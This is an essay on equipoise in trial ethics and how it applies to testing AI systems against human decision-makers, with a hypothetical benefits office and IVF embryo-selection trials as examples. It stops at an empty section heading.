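# Equipoise as a standard for deploying AI systems in place of human decision-makers

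## Randomised trials, and what changes when one arm is an AI

Equipoise is the principle in medical research ethics that researchers may randomly assign people to one of two treatments only while it is uncertain which is better. It applies to randomised controlled trials, the experiments medicine most relies on to find out whether a treatment works. By the end of a trial, one group has often done worse than the other, and its members were in that group only by chance. Researchers owe those people a justification for assigning them at random, and research ethics has mostly offered equipoise. The same problem arises outside medicine whenever an organisation runs an experiment to learn whether an AI system decides better than the people who decide now.

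Nardini (2014), in *The ethics of clinical trials*, sees the problem as one of participants bearing the risk of a trial while the knowledge mostly benefits future patients. A participant may also be randomly assigned something worse than the standard of care, meaning the treatment that people are owed, or would normally get, outside the trial. Consent addresses part of this, since people can knowingly give up having a doctor choose for them, but Nardini does not think it so easily addresses the risk of being assigned to the worse group. The usual reply is that if experts cannot tell beforehand which treatment is better, random assignment is a fair bet, and nobody loses by entering the trial.

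In an invented example, a public office decides applications for a disability benefit. Caseworkers read each file, and a decision takes about eight weeks. They wrongly refuse roughly 8 in 100 people who qualify, some of whom then miss their rent. A company offers the office an AI system that reads the same files and returns a decision in minutes. On several thousand old files, it made fewer mistakes than the caseworkers had. Nobody knows how it would do with live applications, where forms arrive half-finished, applicants phone to explain themselves, and people who are refused may give up instead of appealing.

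### How a trial works

Suppose the office runs a trial that randomly assigns each incoming application to one of two groups, called arms. The AI decides the applications in one arm and caseworkers decide those in the other. The caseworkers are the comparator, the alternative against which the office tests the AI. In a district with no caseworkers to spare, the realistic comparator might be no service at all, and an AI that performs worse than a good caseworker could still be better than no service.

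Random assignment matters because any other way of dividing the applications lets somebody's judgement influence the comparison. If managers send the AI the tidy files, the AI will look good. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a widely used guideline for reporting trials, says the most important advantage of random assignment is usually that it balances the arms even on factors nobody knew about. It also lets statisticians work out how easily luck alone could have produced the difference they see. These advantages depend on nobody being able to predict the next assignment. A clerk who knows that the next file will go to the AI can hold back a sympathetic applicant until it is a caseworker's turn.

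British officials have run a trial much like this one, without the AI. *Test, Learn, Adapt* (Haynes, Service and colleagues, 2012), a paper from the UK government's Behavioural Insights Team, describes how the Department for Work and Pensions compared its usual fortnightly signing-on for jobseekers with cheaper versions, such as signing on by telephone or less often. More than 60,000 people took part. Every alternative that the department tested at sufficient scale lengthened the time people took to find work, so it kept the fortnightly appointment. If the department had instead moved everyone to the telephone in a good year for jobs, the figures might well have looked fine. But the trial also meant that some jobseekers spent longer out of work because of the arm they were assigned to.

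In a cluster trial, researchers randomly assign whole offices, schools, clinics or districts, often because people who work side by side would otherwise pick up each other's methods. This design is less statistically efficient, and it can remove the doctor-patient relationship on which much of medical ethics rests. Binik, Weijer and colleagues (2011) observe in *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* that a trial assigning schools or communities may involve no doctor who owes a duty to any particular patient. The benefits office has no such relationship to begin with. Researchers also don't always obtain consent. Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues (2026) looked at reports of stepped-wedge trials, a cluster design in which every group eventually gets the new option and only the timing varies. Of the reports with a statement about patients' consent, almost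 half recorded that it was waived or not obtained, and many of those gave no clear reason. The main guidance on cluster trials, the Ottawa Statement, dates from 2012, and Taljaard and Weijer (2025) were still identifying its gaps for a forthcoming update.

Blinding means keeping people from knowing which treatment each participant received. Patients who know they are on the new drug may report feeling better, and a doctor who believes in the drug may score them more generously. Full blinding is often impossible, but researchers can usually still blind whoever judges the results. In the benefits office, a panel of senior caseworkers could re-examine every file without knowing whether the AI or a colleague had decided the case.

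Because the AI is much faster, the office may not need it to be more accurate than its staff. It might accept an AI that is slightly less accurate, in which case it needs a non-inferiority trial, which is designed to show that a new option is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. If the office sets the margin at 2 percentage points of wrongful refusals, the result could depend on the size of the trial. Suppose there are 5,000 qualifying applicants in each arm, and the caseworkers wrongly refuse 8% while the AI wrongly refuses 8.5%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data, runs from about 0.6 points better than the caseworkers to 1.6 points worse. The whole interval is within the margin, so the AI passes. With only 2,000 applicants in each arm, the AI would fail with the same refusal rates, because the interval would extend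 to 2.2 points worse. Passing the trial doesn't show that it is acceptable to subject applicants to up to 2 points more wrongful refusals.

The trial has three safeguards. The first is informed consent, which must be voluntary and come from a competent person with adequate information. The benefits office would probably find it hardest to ensure that consent is voluntary, since an applicant who needs the money may suspect that refusing will count against her. The second is a research ethics committee, which must approve the plan before anyone enrols. Binik and colleagues describe it as acting for the state, on behalf of people whom nobody can yet identify. The third is a data monitoring committee, an independent group that sees interim results and can recommend stopping the trial. Each extra look at the data raises the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference, so careful trialists set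 their stopping rules in advance.

### Three roles for an AI

"Using AI" in the benefits office could mean at least three arrangements, and they put different people at risk.

In the advising role, the AI recommends and a caseworker decides. Similarly, in the trial planned in *AI-driven early detection of severe influenza in Jiangsu, China*, clinicians in the AI arm see its output and keep full authority to reject it. Such a trial measures how well people perform with AI advice, which depends a good deal on the person. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, cite a study in which AI advice on skin cancer helped less experienced dermatologists significantly but experienced ones only marginally. When experienced doctors changed a diagnosis they had felt sure of to agree with the AI, they tended to be wrong. The results therefore depend on which clinicians are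 in each arm, and early medical AI trials often involved only a handful of clinicians. If researchers randomly split three senior and three junior doctors into two equal groups, there is a one in ten chance that all the seniors end up in the same group. Genin and Grote propose randomising each pairing of doctor and patient instead, so that every doctor works both with and without the AI.

In the sorting role, the AI decides which cases a human sees. The benefits office could have it approve clearly eligible applicants and pass everyone else to a caseworker, so that it never refuses anyone. Or the office could have it refuse clearly ineligible applicants and pass on the rest. The two schemes might be equally accurate, but in the second the AI makes the final decision on the people who stand to lose most from an error.

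In the deciding role, the AI decides every application and its decision is sent to the applicant. Medical writers call such systems autonomous, though they also use the word for some systems that sort cases. Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, apply it to tools that screen for disease or give clinical recommendations without a specialist's oversight at the point of care. Their example is an AI that examines retinal photographs of children with diabetes for signs of eye disease. A child who screens positive should then see an eye-care professional, who can catch a false alarm, but a child who screens negative may get no assessment other than the AI's.

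Evidence about an AI in one role is a poor guide to how it will perform in another. Genin and Grote disliked trials that pit an AI against clinicians, which they call antagonistic, because they expected AI to assist doctors and thought such trials would show little about assistance. By the same reasoning, an office that plans to replace its caseworkers would learn more from a trial that pits the AI against them than from a study of AI-assisted caseworkers, which would show little about replacement. Retrospective studies of old files can't substitute for either kind of trial. Genin and Grote report that an early system for diagnosing childhood cataracts looked better than doctors in a retrospective study but was less accurate than senior consultants in a randomised trial.

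### What an AI does to the design

Blinding raises unusual problems when one arm is an AI. Staff who know they are being compared with an AI may work unusually hard, which Genin and Grote call the John Henry effect, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. Staff who have an AI to help them may instead rely on it and relax. In a 2020 trial of an AI that spots polyps during colonoscopy, Wang and colleagues tried to balance these effects by giving the control arm a sham system whose alerts marked bubbles and debris. Genin and Grote object, rightly it seems, that the sham alerts distracted the control doctors, which made the AI look better by comparison and exposed patients to needless risk. They would prefer to have a hidden human produce the alerts. Blinding is easier when the AI decides alone, at least for applicants, who get the same letter either way and can agree beforehand not to know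 whether a human or an AI decided.

A bigger worry is that AI trials rely on surrogate outcomes, measures that stand in for what matters, because an AI's output usually comes several steps before anything happens to a person. The polyp system found more polyps, but many were tiny and of debatable relevance to cancer, and finding them can lead to harmful biopsies and treatment. An investigator interviewed for *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials* (Youssef, Nichol and colleagues, 2024) said that an AI can beat humans at a task without improving the result that anyone cares about. Sullivan (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, concludes that evaluation should cover the complete care pathway, including follow-up care and system failures. For the benefits office, agreement with the review panel is a surrogate for whether people who qualify get paid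 in time, so deciding claims in minutes achieves little if the payments team has a two-month queue.

The AI arm may also change during the trial. A drug stays the same throughout, but a vendor may update its model in the third month, and the office will then have tested two systems, neither of them properly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version and warns that control groups may quietly use AI anyway. It covers trials that give people access to AI, but both problems also apply to trials that compare AI with human decision-makers. A caseworker who uses a chatbot is no longer quite the comparator the office had in mind. Fixing the version also has a drawback, because by the time the results arrive, the office may be able to buy only a successor that the trial didn't test.

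The comparator also changes over time. One of Youssef and colleagues' interviewees asked what "usual care" means once a health system already has an AI, since the trial then compares a new AI with an old one. Genin and Grote add that junior clinicians who rely on AI may never acquire their seniors' skill. A benefits office that lets an AI make its decisions for five years may have no experienced caseworkers left to compare the AI with.

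### Testing, deploying and stopping

People who argue about such cases often treat three separate questions as one: whether the office may test the AI on real applicants, whether it may deploy the AI without a test, and whether it must stop testing and deploy the AI for everyone if the AI looks better.

Equipoise was developed for the question about testing. It restricts when people may be randomly assigned, and it has no rule for an office that adopts an AI without a trial. If the managers switch every application to the AI at once, there may be no research participants and no ethics committee, and everyone gets the untested system. Untested practices can do serious harm. Haynes and colleagues recall that for decades doctors gave steroid injections to adults with severe head injuries, on the plausible theory that steroids reduce swelling. Many people opposed a trial because they thought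 they already knew the answer. Researchers eventually ran one and found that patients given steroids were more likely to die, in results published in 2005.

Haynes and colleagues also note that governments often introduce policies region by region, and that few people call this unethical. They think a phased introduction that doubles as a trial is, if anything, more ethical, because it also produces knowledge. This is a good reply to someone who accepts phased introduction and objects only to random allocation, but it does not answer an applicant who thinks the AI should not be deciding her case at all.

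When to stop the trial is a separate question. Suppose that halfway through, the AI is wrongly refusing fewer people. Each further week of random assignment then sends some applicants to what looks like the worse arm. But ending the trial is different from deploying the AI, and the office might have to end it before it has the appeals process that would make deployment tolerable. Much of the dispute over AI concerns whether equipoise, or its absence, can settle further questions such as whether to deploy. The principle is in some doubt even in medicine. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, an article from September 2026, keeps a central role for it in conventional trials but questions its usefulness where the design adapts as results come in.

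Followers of the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman allow a trial as long as the expert community has no consensus on which arm is better, a condition known as clinical equipoise. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody reject this condition because they think it confuses research with treatment. They instead require valuable knowledge, limited risk and consent. For public agencies, the philosopher Douglas MacKay has proposed policy equipoise, which requires that no arm be known to be worse than the best proven policy that is affordable and respects rights. Some think an organisation may, in some circumstances, deploy an AI without a trial. Others put permission and safeguards first, whatever the evidence on accuracy shows.

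They disagree about what to do when the evidence already favours one side, as the old files in the benefits office do. They also disagree about cases where the gains go to people other than those at risk, for instance when taxpayers save money and applicants are harmed by errors. And they differ on who judges the uncertainty and on whether the trial compares the AI with, say, a good caseworker or an eight-week wait.

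## Clinical equipoise: disagreement among experts as the condition for a trial

Clinical equipoise began as a repair to a stricter rule. In *Medical Experimentation* (1974), the Harvard law professor Charles Fried discussed the conflict between random assignment and a doctor's duty to use her best judgement for each patient. Most readers take from him the rule that a doctor may enrol a patient only if she is personally indifferent between the treatments in the trial. Teaching slides from the US National Institutes of Health describe his central concern as preserving personalised care. The rule is appealing because patients assume that their doctor is not withholding a better option, and a doctor who is truly indifferent has no preferred option to withhold. The book later went out of print, and Dove's *Book review* (2017) covers a new edition that Franklin Miller, by then a prominent opponent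 of equipoise, helped to edit.

In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, Freedman (1987) took the term "equipoise" from Fried and kept his requirement of uncertainty about which treatment is better. He applied it to every arm of every controlled trial, randomised or not, so researchers would have to drop any arm known to be worse than the others. If one treatment proved clearly better during a trial, they might have to stop the trial and offer that treatment to everyone. But he denied that the individual investigator had to be uncertain.

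### Why exact balance does not last

Freedman used the term "theoretical equipoise" for an exact balance of all the evidence for two treatments, including published data, basic science, a doctor's experience and perhaps her gut feeling. Such a balance would rarely last until the first patient arrived. People who design a trial of a new treatment have some reason to think it is promising, and by the time they have gathered those reasons they are usually no longer neutral. If an investigator then tells a patient "we do not know" which treatment is better, she may mislead him. He will think that no evidence favors either treatment, when she means only that no controlled study has yet reached statistical significance.

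T. C. Chalmers proposed randomising from the first patient, before evidence could build up. But researchers often need to do uncontrolled work first, such as to set the dose, and early randomisation doesn't stop evidence from building up during the trial. Late in a trial, when the difference between the arms is just short of significance, investigators may feel uneasy about enrolling more patients. Freedman pointed out that the last pair of patients contributes no more to the statistical conclusion than the first pair did, so investigators who are uneasy at the end should have been uneasy almost from the beginning.

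Results from just two patients can upset an exact balance in a doctor's beliefs about two treatments. Suppose she knows nothing about either treatment and regards every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each. She puts the chance that the new treatment is better at 50%. If one patient then recovers on the new treatment and one fails to recover on the old, Bayes' rule raises that chance to about 83%. Few doctors start out knowing so little, and for most of them the shift would be much smaller, but any shift upsets an exact balance.

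Even the way researchers present their data can upset an exact balance between two treatments. Two survival curves may look different long before the difference means anything, and how far apart they look depends on the graph's scale and when it was drawn. A five-point pain scale can turn a slight difference into a whole step. A hunch would also upset the balance, since a doctor who must recommend what she thinks best would have to act on it, and an equally good doctor with the opposite hunch would have to recommend the other treatment. Most treatment decisions also weigh effectiveness against side effects and many other factors, and it is hard to say what an exact balance between such different things would be.

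Freedman also worried that trials could fail if investigators lacked equipoise. He cited a trial of breast cancer surgery that closed because too few patients enrolled, which its investigators blamed largely on their own lack of equipoise. He did not think the problem could be solved by having a data monitoring committee keep interim results from investigators, because doctors have a duty to find out whatever bears on a patient's treatment. He compared agreeing not to see the results with failing to call the laboratory for a test result.

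### Good medicine as a professional consensus

Freedman's replacement starts from the usual reason for a trial, which is that doctors disagree, or soon will, about how to treat some group of patients. Some prefer the standard treatment and others the new one. Each side recognises that the other has evidence but thinks its own view is correct overall. Freedman called this clinical equipoise.

He then asked what a doctor owes a patient in this situation. He argued that the profession, not the individual doctor, sets the standard for competent medicine, and he quoted Fried's remark that good medicine "is the product of a professional consensus". Doctors earn their licences by learning what the profession has validated, not by guessing well. Courts judge malpractice by comparing a doctor with other practitioners. They would not fault her for setting aside her own preference for a treatment if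 her colleagues did not share it and she had no evidence that would convince them. So where the profession has no consensus on which of two treatments is better, either one is good medicine, and a trial that assigns one by chance does not deprive the patient of anything her doctor owes her.

Freedman set two formal conditions for a trial. Clinical equipoise must exist at the start, and the design must make it reasonable to expect that a successful trial will end it. The first condition rules out trials of discredited remedies such as Laetrile, a supposed cancer cure, however much political pressure their supporters apply, because no experts support them. The second rules out what he called "fastidious" trials, in which researchers seek a clean answer by narrowing the study so much that practising doctors can't use the result.

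An investigator can meet both conditions while firmly preferring one arm. Freedman imagined investigators telling an ethics committee that they would want the new treatment for themselves or their families. He thought the trial would still be clearly ethical, though many people would disagree, as long as the investigators recognised that colleagues they consider responsible and competent prefer the other treatment. They can tell patients about the disagreement and their own preference, and may be obliged to if that preference is decided and based on more than a hunch. The patient can then consider that it is probably by chance that she is seeing this doctor and not an equally competent one with the opposite view. If she would still rather follow her own doctor's judgement, she can decline to take part.

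The same standard applies once results come in. Clinical equipoise lasts until the people who can see the data believe that no open-minded clinician who saw the data would still favour the arm with the worse results. Freedman accepted that deciding when to stop a trial would sometimes be hard, though he expected such cases to be unusual.

In the benefits office, the managers who tested the AI on old files may well believe it works. They could still run a trial if people who know the work disagreed in good faith about how well the AI would handle live applications. The trial would have to use ordinary applications, including incomplete ones, because sceptical caseworkers would rightly ignore good results on tidy ones.

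The argument is weakest where it moves from professional consensus to what a doctor owes her patient. A doctor can meet the minimum set by malpractice law and still give a patient something other than the treatment she would have recommended, and a patient who chose her for her judgement might reasonably object. Freedman plausibly holds that a hunch should carry no ethical weight, but it is harder to dismiss a considered preference based on evidence that the doctor's colleagues have seen and interpreted differently.

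### Consent and altruism

Freedman held that a trial requires uncertainty about which treatment is better, even if patients consent to take part. The philosopher Arthur Schafer had argued that the choice of treatment ultimately belongs to the patient, whose values may make the options equally acceptable even when the doctor prefers one. For instance, a doctor might favour the more effective of two drugs, while a patient who dreads its side effects considers the two about equal. Freedman replied that this might work where the side effects are known and differ, but not in a trial meant to find out whether a treatment works. He also thought Schafer confused consent with competence. If a patient refuses the best treatment and demands a worse one, the doctor faces a difficult decision about whether to agree. Schafer's proposal would have her offer the worse treatment in the first place, which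 a competent doctor doesn't do even if the patient would accept it.

The statistician Paul Meier appealed to altruism. He suggested that most of us would give up a modest expected gain to help researchers learn something valuable, just as we accept small risks every day for convenience or to save money. Freedman called such proposals "counsels of desperation", since they save trials by giving up the duty that made trials hard to justify. He also doubted that they would work, because trials need many participants, and the very ill people whom many of the most important trials are for may not feel altruistic. Their doctors may also refuse. The philosopher Don Marquis had gone further, wondering whether anything less than an ethics that permitted conscripting patients could justify present practice. Freedman answered that conscription would let the practice continue without justifying it, and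 that it would have to include doctors too.

Freedman's reply to Schafer could also be made against clinical equipoise, since a doctor who enrols patients under it may also be offering them a treatment she believes is worse. Freedman can distinguish the two cases only by saying that a belief her profession does not share isn't a professional judgement. Someone who rejects that claim, as Franklin Miller and Howard Brody do, has no reason to think consent is a worse basis for trials than expert disagreement.

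### Two requirements for two parties

In *Rehabilitating Equipoise* (2003), Paul Miller and Charles Weijer tried to keep both Fried's requirement and Freedman's by treating them as answers to separate questions. Fried's requirement, that the doctor be genuinely uncertain, concerns her duty to her patient. Freedman's concerns whether a review board, acting for society, should approve the trial at all. They argued that each justification is incomplete without the other. They also denied that consent could replace either requirement, because doctors' duties and wider social standards help to define "the boundaries of consent" (quoted in *In the Literature*, 2004).

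Menikoff (2003), in *Equipoise*, disputed Miller and Weijer's reading of Fried. He argued that Fried was not promoting equipoise at all, and that Fried's key point was the patient's right to know about a trial and decide whether to join it, whatever the state of the evidence. Miller and Weijer (2003) replied in *Will the Real Charles Fried Please Stand Up?* They agreed that for Fried equipoise could never excuse a failure to obtain consent, but maintained that his main concern was personal care, and that sick people still have a right to it after signing a consent form.

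If both requirements must hold, a doctor with a decided preference can no longer enrol her own patients, even in a trial that the board has rightly approved. This brings back part of the problem that Freedman set out to remove, and how large a part depends on how much uncertainty counts as genuine. Separating the two requirements is more helpful for AI outside medicine. Fried's requirement hardly applies in the benefits office, where nobody owes an applicant a doctor's personal care, but someone acting for the public must still decide whether to approve the trial, and they can use Freedman's requirement to do so.

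### Embryo selection before the trials

With AI, experts may also be unsure exactly what they are uncertain about, because its results depend on its role and on the people who work with it. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a useful example because researchers argued about equipoise for AI there before anyone had published a randomised trial, and results from two trials are now available.

In IVF, a clinic fertilises eggs in the laboratory and grows the embryos for about five or six days, by which time two to four have typically reached the blastocyst stage. An embryologist grades these by their appearance under a microscope (their morphology) and chooses one to transfer to the womb. The clinic freezes any others that seem viable. Embryologists often disagree about which embryo to choose. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* (Dirican, 2026) describes a study in which ten experienced embryologists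 each picked one embryo in each of 100 cases. All ten chose the same embryo in only half of the cases.

By 2021 several groups had built AI systems to select embryos for IVF, and the systems had scored well in tests. In *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization*, Afnan, Rudin and colleagues (2021) explained why these scores were poor evidence of how well the systems would choose. One model, called IVY, had an area under the curve of 0.93, which means that, given one random embryo that had led to a pregnancy and one that had not, it would score the first higher 93% of the time. But most of the embryos in its data were so poor that clinics would have discarded them anyway, whereas an embryologist has to choose among several that look good. Another system sorted good embryos from poor ones with 97% accuracy, but the test left out those of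 fair quality. Afnan and colleagues also imagined a model that had only learned to guess the mother's age from the image. It could score well across many couples, because age predicts success, but it would be useless for choosing between two embryos from the same couple.

For these reasons, Afnan and colleagues found it very difficult to tell whether equipoise existed, especially for "black-box" models, whose reasoning nobody can follow or whose owners keep it secret. They would need to know whether a clinic would use the AI for every case or only the difficult ones, whether clinicians would always follow it, and which patients the published scores represented. It was also unclear whether an embryologist working with a more understandable model might do better than either alone. They wanted a validation study on data from new clinics, followed by randomised trials, and considered it premature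 to use the systems in ordinary care before then.

Part of the difficulty comes from how Afnan and colleagues define equipoise. For them, it exists when nobody knows or reasonably believes that the new method is significantly better or worse. Freedman's first condition requires only that competent people disagree. In 2021 they did, since developers had published their results and critics had published reasons for doubt, so a trial looks permissible by that condition. But the surgeons and physicians Freedman had in mind had mostly seen patients treated both ways. People have much less evidence when they disagree about a model that none of them can inspect, based on its scores on an easier task. A validation study would at least give them evidence about the choice that clinics face.

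### Two trials and two margins

Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF*, enrolled 1,066 women in a trial at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe between January 2020 and September 2022. All were under 42 and had at least two embryos to choose from on day five. The AI, iDAScore, scores embryos from time-lapse images, and its developers had trained and evaluated it on 115,832 embryos from 18 centres. The investigators used the same version throughout the trial. For each patient, an embryologist chose an embryo by a standard grading scheme and recorded the choice before a computer assigned the patient to an arm. In the control arm the clinic transferred the embryologist's choice, and in the AI arm it transferred the embryo with the highest AI score, so the AI decided in place of the embryologist. Neither the patient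 nor her doctor knew the arm until after the first transfer.

The trial used a non-inferiority margin of 5 percentage points on clinical pregnancy, defined as a heartbeat on ultrasound after seven to nine weeks. The rate was 46.5% in the AI arm and 48.2% in the control arm. The 95% confidence interval ran from 7.7 points worse for the AI to 4.3 points better, so the trial did not show non-inferiority. The live birth rates were 39.8% in the AI arm and 43.5% in the control arm, a difference that chance could also explain. In a small substudy, the AI took about 21 seconds to assess a patient's embryos, while an embryologist took nearly three and a half minutes.

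The planning shows how an investigator's preference can affect a trial. Vitrolife, which makes the incubators used in the trial and sells iDAScore, paid for it, and Vitrolife employees helped to design it and write it up, although independent organisations collected and analysed the data. The team calculated the trial's size by assuming that the AI would *raise* the pregnancy rate by 5 points, which required 494 women per arm. If they had assumed no difference, the same formula would have required about 1,900. Illingworth and colleagues attributed the lack of power to an unexpectedly high pregnancy rate in the control arm, where they had expected 35.4%. The higher rate explains very little, because it would have raised the requirement only to about 525 women per arm, and the trial had 533, but the 5-point gain they had assumed didn't appear.

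Freedman would not have objected to their optimism, but his second condition is a problem for them. A trial that can succeed only if its investigators are right about the size of the benefit is poorly suited to settling a dispute with people who think they are wrong. Illingworth and colleagues estimate that showing non-inferiority would take about 7,800 participants if the true difference is 1.7 points, which they call impractical. If no feasible trial can resolve a disagreement, it is doubtful whether Freedman's conditions allow anyone to run one, even when the disagreement is real.

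The 5-point margin was also less strict than it looks. The AI and the embryologist picked the same embryo for 66% of the women in the AI arm, so the choice of method could not affect their outcomes. A loss of 5 points across all patients would therefore mean a loss of nearly 15 points among the third for whom the picks differed.

A second trial had the opposite result. In May 2026 the US FDA cleared Embryo Predict, an AI made by Alife Health, and the agency's summary (FDA, 2026) describes the company's LOTUS trial at seven American clinics. The AI advised embryologists, who saw its scores after grading the embryos themselves and could overrule it. In 25 of 133 cases the clinic transferred an embryo other than the top-scoring one. The trial enrolled 444 women, of whom 283 were in the main analysis. The pregnancy rate was 72.9% with the AI and 68.0% without it, and the confidence interval for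 the difference ran from 5.7 points worse to 15.6 points better. The lower end was within the trial's 10-point margin, so the AI was non-inferior.

Chang (2026), in *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*, takes the conflicting verdicts as a sign that clinics should judge each product separately. That is sensible, but the different margins are enough to explain the conflict. LOTUS would have failed with a 5-point margin, and iDAScore would have passed with a 10-point margin. Expert disagreement may justify starting a trial, but it does not determine how much worse an AI may perform and still pass.

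Alife also ran a study without live patients, in which five embryologists and the AI chose among embryos whose outcomes were already known. Where all five embryologists agreed and the AI chose differently, the AI's choices had led to pregnancy 63.1% of the time and the embryologists' choices 54.5%. This result counts slightly against the view that good practice should rest on consensus. A defender of that view can fairly reply that five people agreeing about an embryo is weaker evidence of good practice than a profession agreeing about how to choose one. In the summary that the FDA published, Alife acknowledges that its data do not support a claim of better pregnancy outcomes than the standard of care.

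### What the experts think now

The profession has not reached a consensus. In a committee opinion, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) recommends caution and wants more well-designed prospective studies, including randomised trials, before widespread adoption. ASRM's *Artificial intelligence in the in vitro fertilization laboratory* (2026) also states that the trial by Illingworth and colleagues showed no harm from AI selection, which is a misreading because the trial's result was compatible with 7.7 fewer pregnancies per 100 women. Clinics have not waited for agreement, and Chang cites surveys in which the share of IVF professionals using AI for any purpose rose from about 25% in 2022 to 53% in 2025.

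The subject of the disagreement has also changed. Dirican argues that better ranking cannot raise the total number of live births when a clinic transfers a patient's frozen embryos one after another, because she eventually receives every viable one and the AI changes only the order. This assumes that she continues until none are left, but some patients will stop sooner because of the cost or strain. If Dirican is broadly right, an AI could still shorten the time to pregnancy or reduce failed transfers, and experts would have to weigh those gains and the embryologists' saved time against a possible small drop in the chance of success per transfer. A new trial of 520 participants, *Noninvasive Implantation Potential vs Morphology-Based Selection in IVF Single Blastocyst Transfer* (2026), concentrates on women aged 35 to 43 or with repeated miscarriages. It tests an AI that combines an embryo's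 appearance with genetic traces in the fluid it grew in. Vitrolife now offers a second version of iDAScore, so clinics deciding whether to buy it must rely on a randomised trial of the first version.

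## The critics: research is not treatment, so limit the risk instead

Freedman tried to show that patients in a trial can still get good medicine. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody think this is the wrong thing to promise. (Paul Miller, who defends equipoise with Charles Weijer, is a different person.) They hold that research exists to produce knowledge and needs its own ethics. In their view, participants need protection from excessive risk and exploitation, and a rule borrowed from treatment provides it poorly.

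Their objection to equipoise began with a debate over placebos. In 1994, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Rothman and Michels condemned trials that give some patients a placebo when an effective treatment exists. Franklin Miller thought some of these trials were justified, and in working out why, he found that his reasons conflicted with clinical equipoise. He recruited Brody, who had long believed that treatment and research have different ethics. Their first joint paper, in 2002, drew 15 commentaries, some of which attacked it as heretical or dangerous. A year later, in *A critique of clinical equipoise*, they called for abandoning the principle.

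### Two principles under one name

Miller and Brody (2007), in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics*, argue that equipoise combines two principles that people rarely separate. The honest null hypothesis principle requires a trial to address a worthwhile question whose answer nobody knows. The no inferior treatment principle forbids researchers from randomly assigning anyone to an option known to be worse than another arm or than the established treatment. Everyone accepts the first principle, since a trial without an open question would be pointless. Miller and Brody suspect that its obvious truth has made the second seem equally obvious.

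They illustrate the difference with an early trial of a new drug for depression. Scientific knowledge and an earlier study, in which patients knew they were taking the drug, suggest that it may work. Nobody knows whether it would beat a placebo, so the trial has an honest null hypothesis. But several existing drugs have already beaten placebos, so patients in the placebo arm go without a treatment that works, which breaks the rule against inferior treatment. Accepting one principle therefore does not commit anyone to the other. Similarly, the benefits office might honestly wonder whether its AI decides better than a one-page checklist, even if everyone knows that caseworkers do better than the checklist.

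Freedman and his colleagues responded to the depression case by arguing that the useful question was whether the new drug is as good as existing ones, which researchers can study with a non-inferiority trial and no placebo. Miller and Brody reply that doctors may also want to know whether the drug beats a placebo, and that a non-inferiority trial can mislead when symptoms come and go and many patients improve on a placebo. If the two drugs do equally well, it may be that both worked or that neither did. This is a good reply for depression, and it would probably hold for a chatbot that offers counselling. It is much weaker for the benefits office, because a wrongly refused claim stays refused unless someone corrects it.

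The debate continued in the *BMJ* in 2017, in *Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?* Spencer Hey, Alex John London and Charles Weijer defended equipoise, and Annette Rid and Franklin Miller opposed it. The defenders argued that equipoise also prevents waste, citing a review by Fergusson and colleagues of 64 trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery. The estimate of its effect had settled after 12 trials, so a requirement of equipoise could have prevented the other 52, which exposed thousands of patients to inferior care. But the example does not favour either side, because there was no honest null hypothesis left by the thirteenth trial, and Miller and Brody would have rejected the later trials for that reason alone.

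London and Weijer also argue that equipoise is less strict than its critics suppose. It permits a placebo when no standard treatment exists, or when the evidence for the standard treatment is in doubt. Neither is true of the depression trial as Miller and Brody describe it, so the two pairs still disagree about that case.

### The doctor who tosses a coin

Miller and Brody also object that no doctor treating a patient would choose a drug by tossing a coin, or agree not to know which drug she had given. On Freedman's account, this counts as proper care as long as the drug is no worse than the accepted one. They say his account reduces the doctor to "a medication-dispensing machine". They think treatment essentially involves judging what is best for a particular patient. If researchers had the duties of treating doctors, randomised and blinded trials would always be wrong, however evenly experts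 were divided. Nearly everyone thinks such trials can be right, so researchers must have different duties.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* describes an early example. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided 12 sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different remedy. Two men got oranges and lemons and were fit again within a week. Two others got seawater, which Lind strongly believed was a bad idea. Experts had not agreed on a treatment, so a follower of Freedman can defend the trial. But Lind was not giving the two men on seawater what he judged best for them.

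London defends equipoise but accepts much of this criticism. In a 2020 handbook chapter, also called *Equipoise*, he notes that the supposed conflict between useful research and doctors' duties has become a dogma of research ethics. If research rules were based on doctors' duties, a trial with the same risks would face different rules depending on whether a doctor or an economist ran it. The duties are also hard to define. A duty never to impair a patient's health would forbid a doctor from letting him donate a kidney, but a duty that permits donation allows some risk for other people's benefit without setting a limit on it.

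London therefore bases equipoise on what free and equal people owe one another. A trial must not undermine any participant's standing as the equal of the other participants and of the people the research will serve. A person's basic interests are, roughly, her ability to form and pursue a plan for her life. When sickness or something similar threatens those interests, she must get an option that at least a reasonable minority of experts would consider best for her. This condition is close to Freedman's, but London applies it to each participant separately, and it does not depend on anyone being a doctor.

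He can also partly answer the complaint about coins with Freedman's point that chance already helps decide which doctor a patient sees. Miller and Brody could reply that whichever doctor she sees will at least think about her case. That reply has little force in the benefits office, where nobody owes an applicant personal care. The argument about coins seriously weakens Freedman's version of equipoise, but it has little bearing on trials outside medicine.

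### One risk judged by two standards

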